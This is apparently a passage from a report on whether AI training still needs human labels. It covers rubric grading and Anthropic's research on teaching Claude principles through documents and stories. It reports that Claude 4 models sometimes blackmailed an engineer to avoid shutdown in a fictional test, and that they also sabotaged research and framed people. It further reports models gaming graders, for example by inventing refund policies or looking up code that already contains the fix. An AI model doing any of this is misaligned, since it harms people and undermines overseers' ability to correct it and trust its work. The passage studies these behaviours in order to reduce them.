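Scoring and training repeat many times without further human work. Scoring 64 attempts against a rubric of three criteria produces 192 verdicts, but an omission in the rubric affects all of them. If no criterion penalises invented refund policies, the model may learn to invent them. Interviewees named such cheating as their main concern, and one said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". In programming, for example, a model may look up a later version of the software that already contains the fix.

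### Teaching principles through documents and stories

Developers can also supervise a model with prose. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded to a failure in its Claude 4 models. In a fictional test, the model learned from a company's emails that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models sometimes tried to blackmail the engineer.

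Claude 4 was trained to behave well mostly through human feedback on ordinary chats, in which it had no tools. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar setting, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, much of it from science fiction. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with this explanation.

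They tried several kinds of extra training data, all written by Claude. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples with more reasoning about ethics | 3% |
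| More of these reasoned examples, about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, 3 million tokens | 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The AI does the right thing in both the plain and the reasoned examples, so labeling them only "good" or "bad" would not have distinguished them. The reasoned examples worked better because of their explanations. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives an opinion, yet they worked as well as a set of reasoned examples 28 times larger. Claude drafted each advice reply and then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution in view, and nearly all the benefit depended on that rewrite.

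A second method resembles pretraining. Models wrote documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, and the researchers trained a base model to predict this text before training it on ordinary chats. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In another experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

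Neither method required people to compare replies or write model answers. People mainly contributed the constitution, a 20,000-word document that Anthropic uses in both supervised and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Claude's Constitution, with Amanda Askell*). This is good evidence that a written standard can replace many labels. But the Claude model that wrote the advice had learned from human feedback, so the method is not strictly unsupervised. The researchers also worked mainly with Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models, and have no systematic evidence on whether the method works better or worse as models grow.

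One comparison is direct evidence against human preference labels. Researchers used Anthropic's reward model, which was trained on preferences, to select the best examples of resisting temptation. This worked even less well than having a language model check that the AI had behaved properly. The researchers suspect that the reward model was poor at identifying proper conduct in this unfamiliar setting.

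### The mix of signals in current models

Anthropic now trains its models' conduct in three ways: on model-written documents and stories, on model-written conversations that follow the constitution, and through reinforcement learning in varied environments. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of these methods add up. Training still includes human feedback, along with automatic checks on tasks such as coding.

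Barber and Denain report that developers reuse successful attempts from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised training, including in midtraining. If a person wrote the grader that identified the successful attempts, the next model can learn from that person's judgement before post-training starts.

### Whether labels are necessary or only cheap

Buying labels shows that a developer expected them to be worth more than their price, but it doesn't show that training would fail without them. If labels cost very little compared with compute, a developer might buy them for a tiny improvement. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of compute per task. A task priced at $200 to $2,000 would therefore make up between 8% and 45% of the combined cost. At 8%, developers might buy labels simply because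 they are cheap. That doesn't explain buying them at 45%, since the same money could nearly double the compute.

Bad tasks can also waste compute, so good ones become more valuable as training runs get larger. This is close to the sceptic's position that larger models make supervision more productive.

The unsupervised Claude 4 Sonnet assistant roughly matched its human-supervised counterpart, so Anthropic could perhaps replace some of its preference labels with little loss in performance. Developers in close competition may keep buying labels for small gains, or because changing a training method that works is risky, so we can't tell from their budgets whether they need the labels.

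Total spending can also rise while each task needs fewer labels. Suppose a developer once used 1,000 labels for each of 10 tasks and now uses 50 for each of 1,000 tasks. Labels per task have fallen by 95%, but the total has risen from 10,000 to 50,000. The rule that mathematicians earn nothing for easy problems has a similar effect, because developers stop paying for labels where the model already succeeds and spend the money on harder work. Believers in scale may therefore be right that labels lose their value on a fixed task, even though the companies with the largest models keep buying more.

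### Labels for testing

A shop that trains its sorter without labels still needs labels to test it. If it wants to know whether the sorter beats a supervised one, the number of test labels depends on how close they are. For a 95% confidence interval that just excludes a tie, the shop needs about

n = 3.84 · d / g²

labelled messages, where g is the difference in accuracy and d is the share of messages that exactly one of the two sorters gets right. If d is 10%, a gap of 5 points takes about 150 labels to detect, while a gap of 1 point takes about 3,800. Two very similar sorters disagree less often, which lowers d and the number of labels. Still, a method that nearly matches supervision can need more labels to test than the supervised method needed for training.

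Test labels also have to be more accurate than training labels. Staff at Mechanize say that developers pay more per test case for evaluations than for training environments, because researchers have little time and need cases with less noise. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this claim, but the reasoning is plausible. A reinforcement learning run can average out some errors over thousands of tasks, while a few errors in a small test can reverse a comparison.

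The test must also differ from the training data. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on scenarios that resembled their tests, it misbehaved less on those tests, but its results on separate audits did not improve. With only the first set of tests, they would have thought the problem was solved. They also chose models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't recognise it. Later models may well have been trained on text about the scenario, so testing them fairly requires new scenarios and a new decision about what counts as misbehaviour in each.
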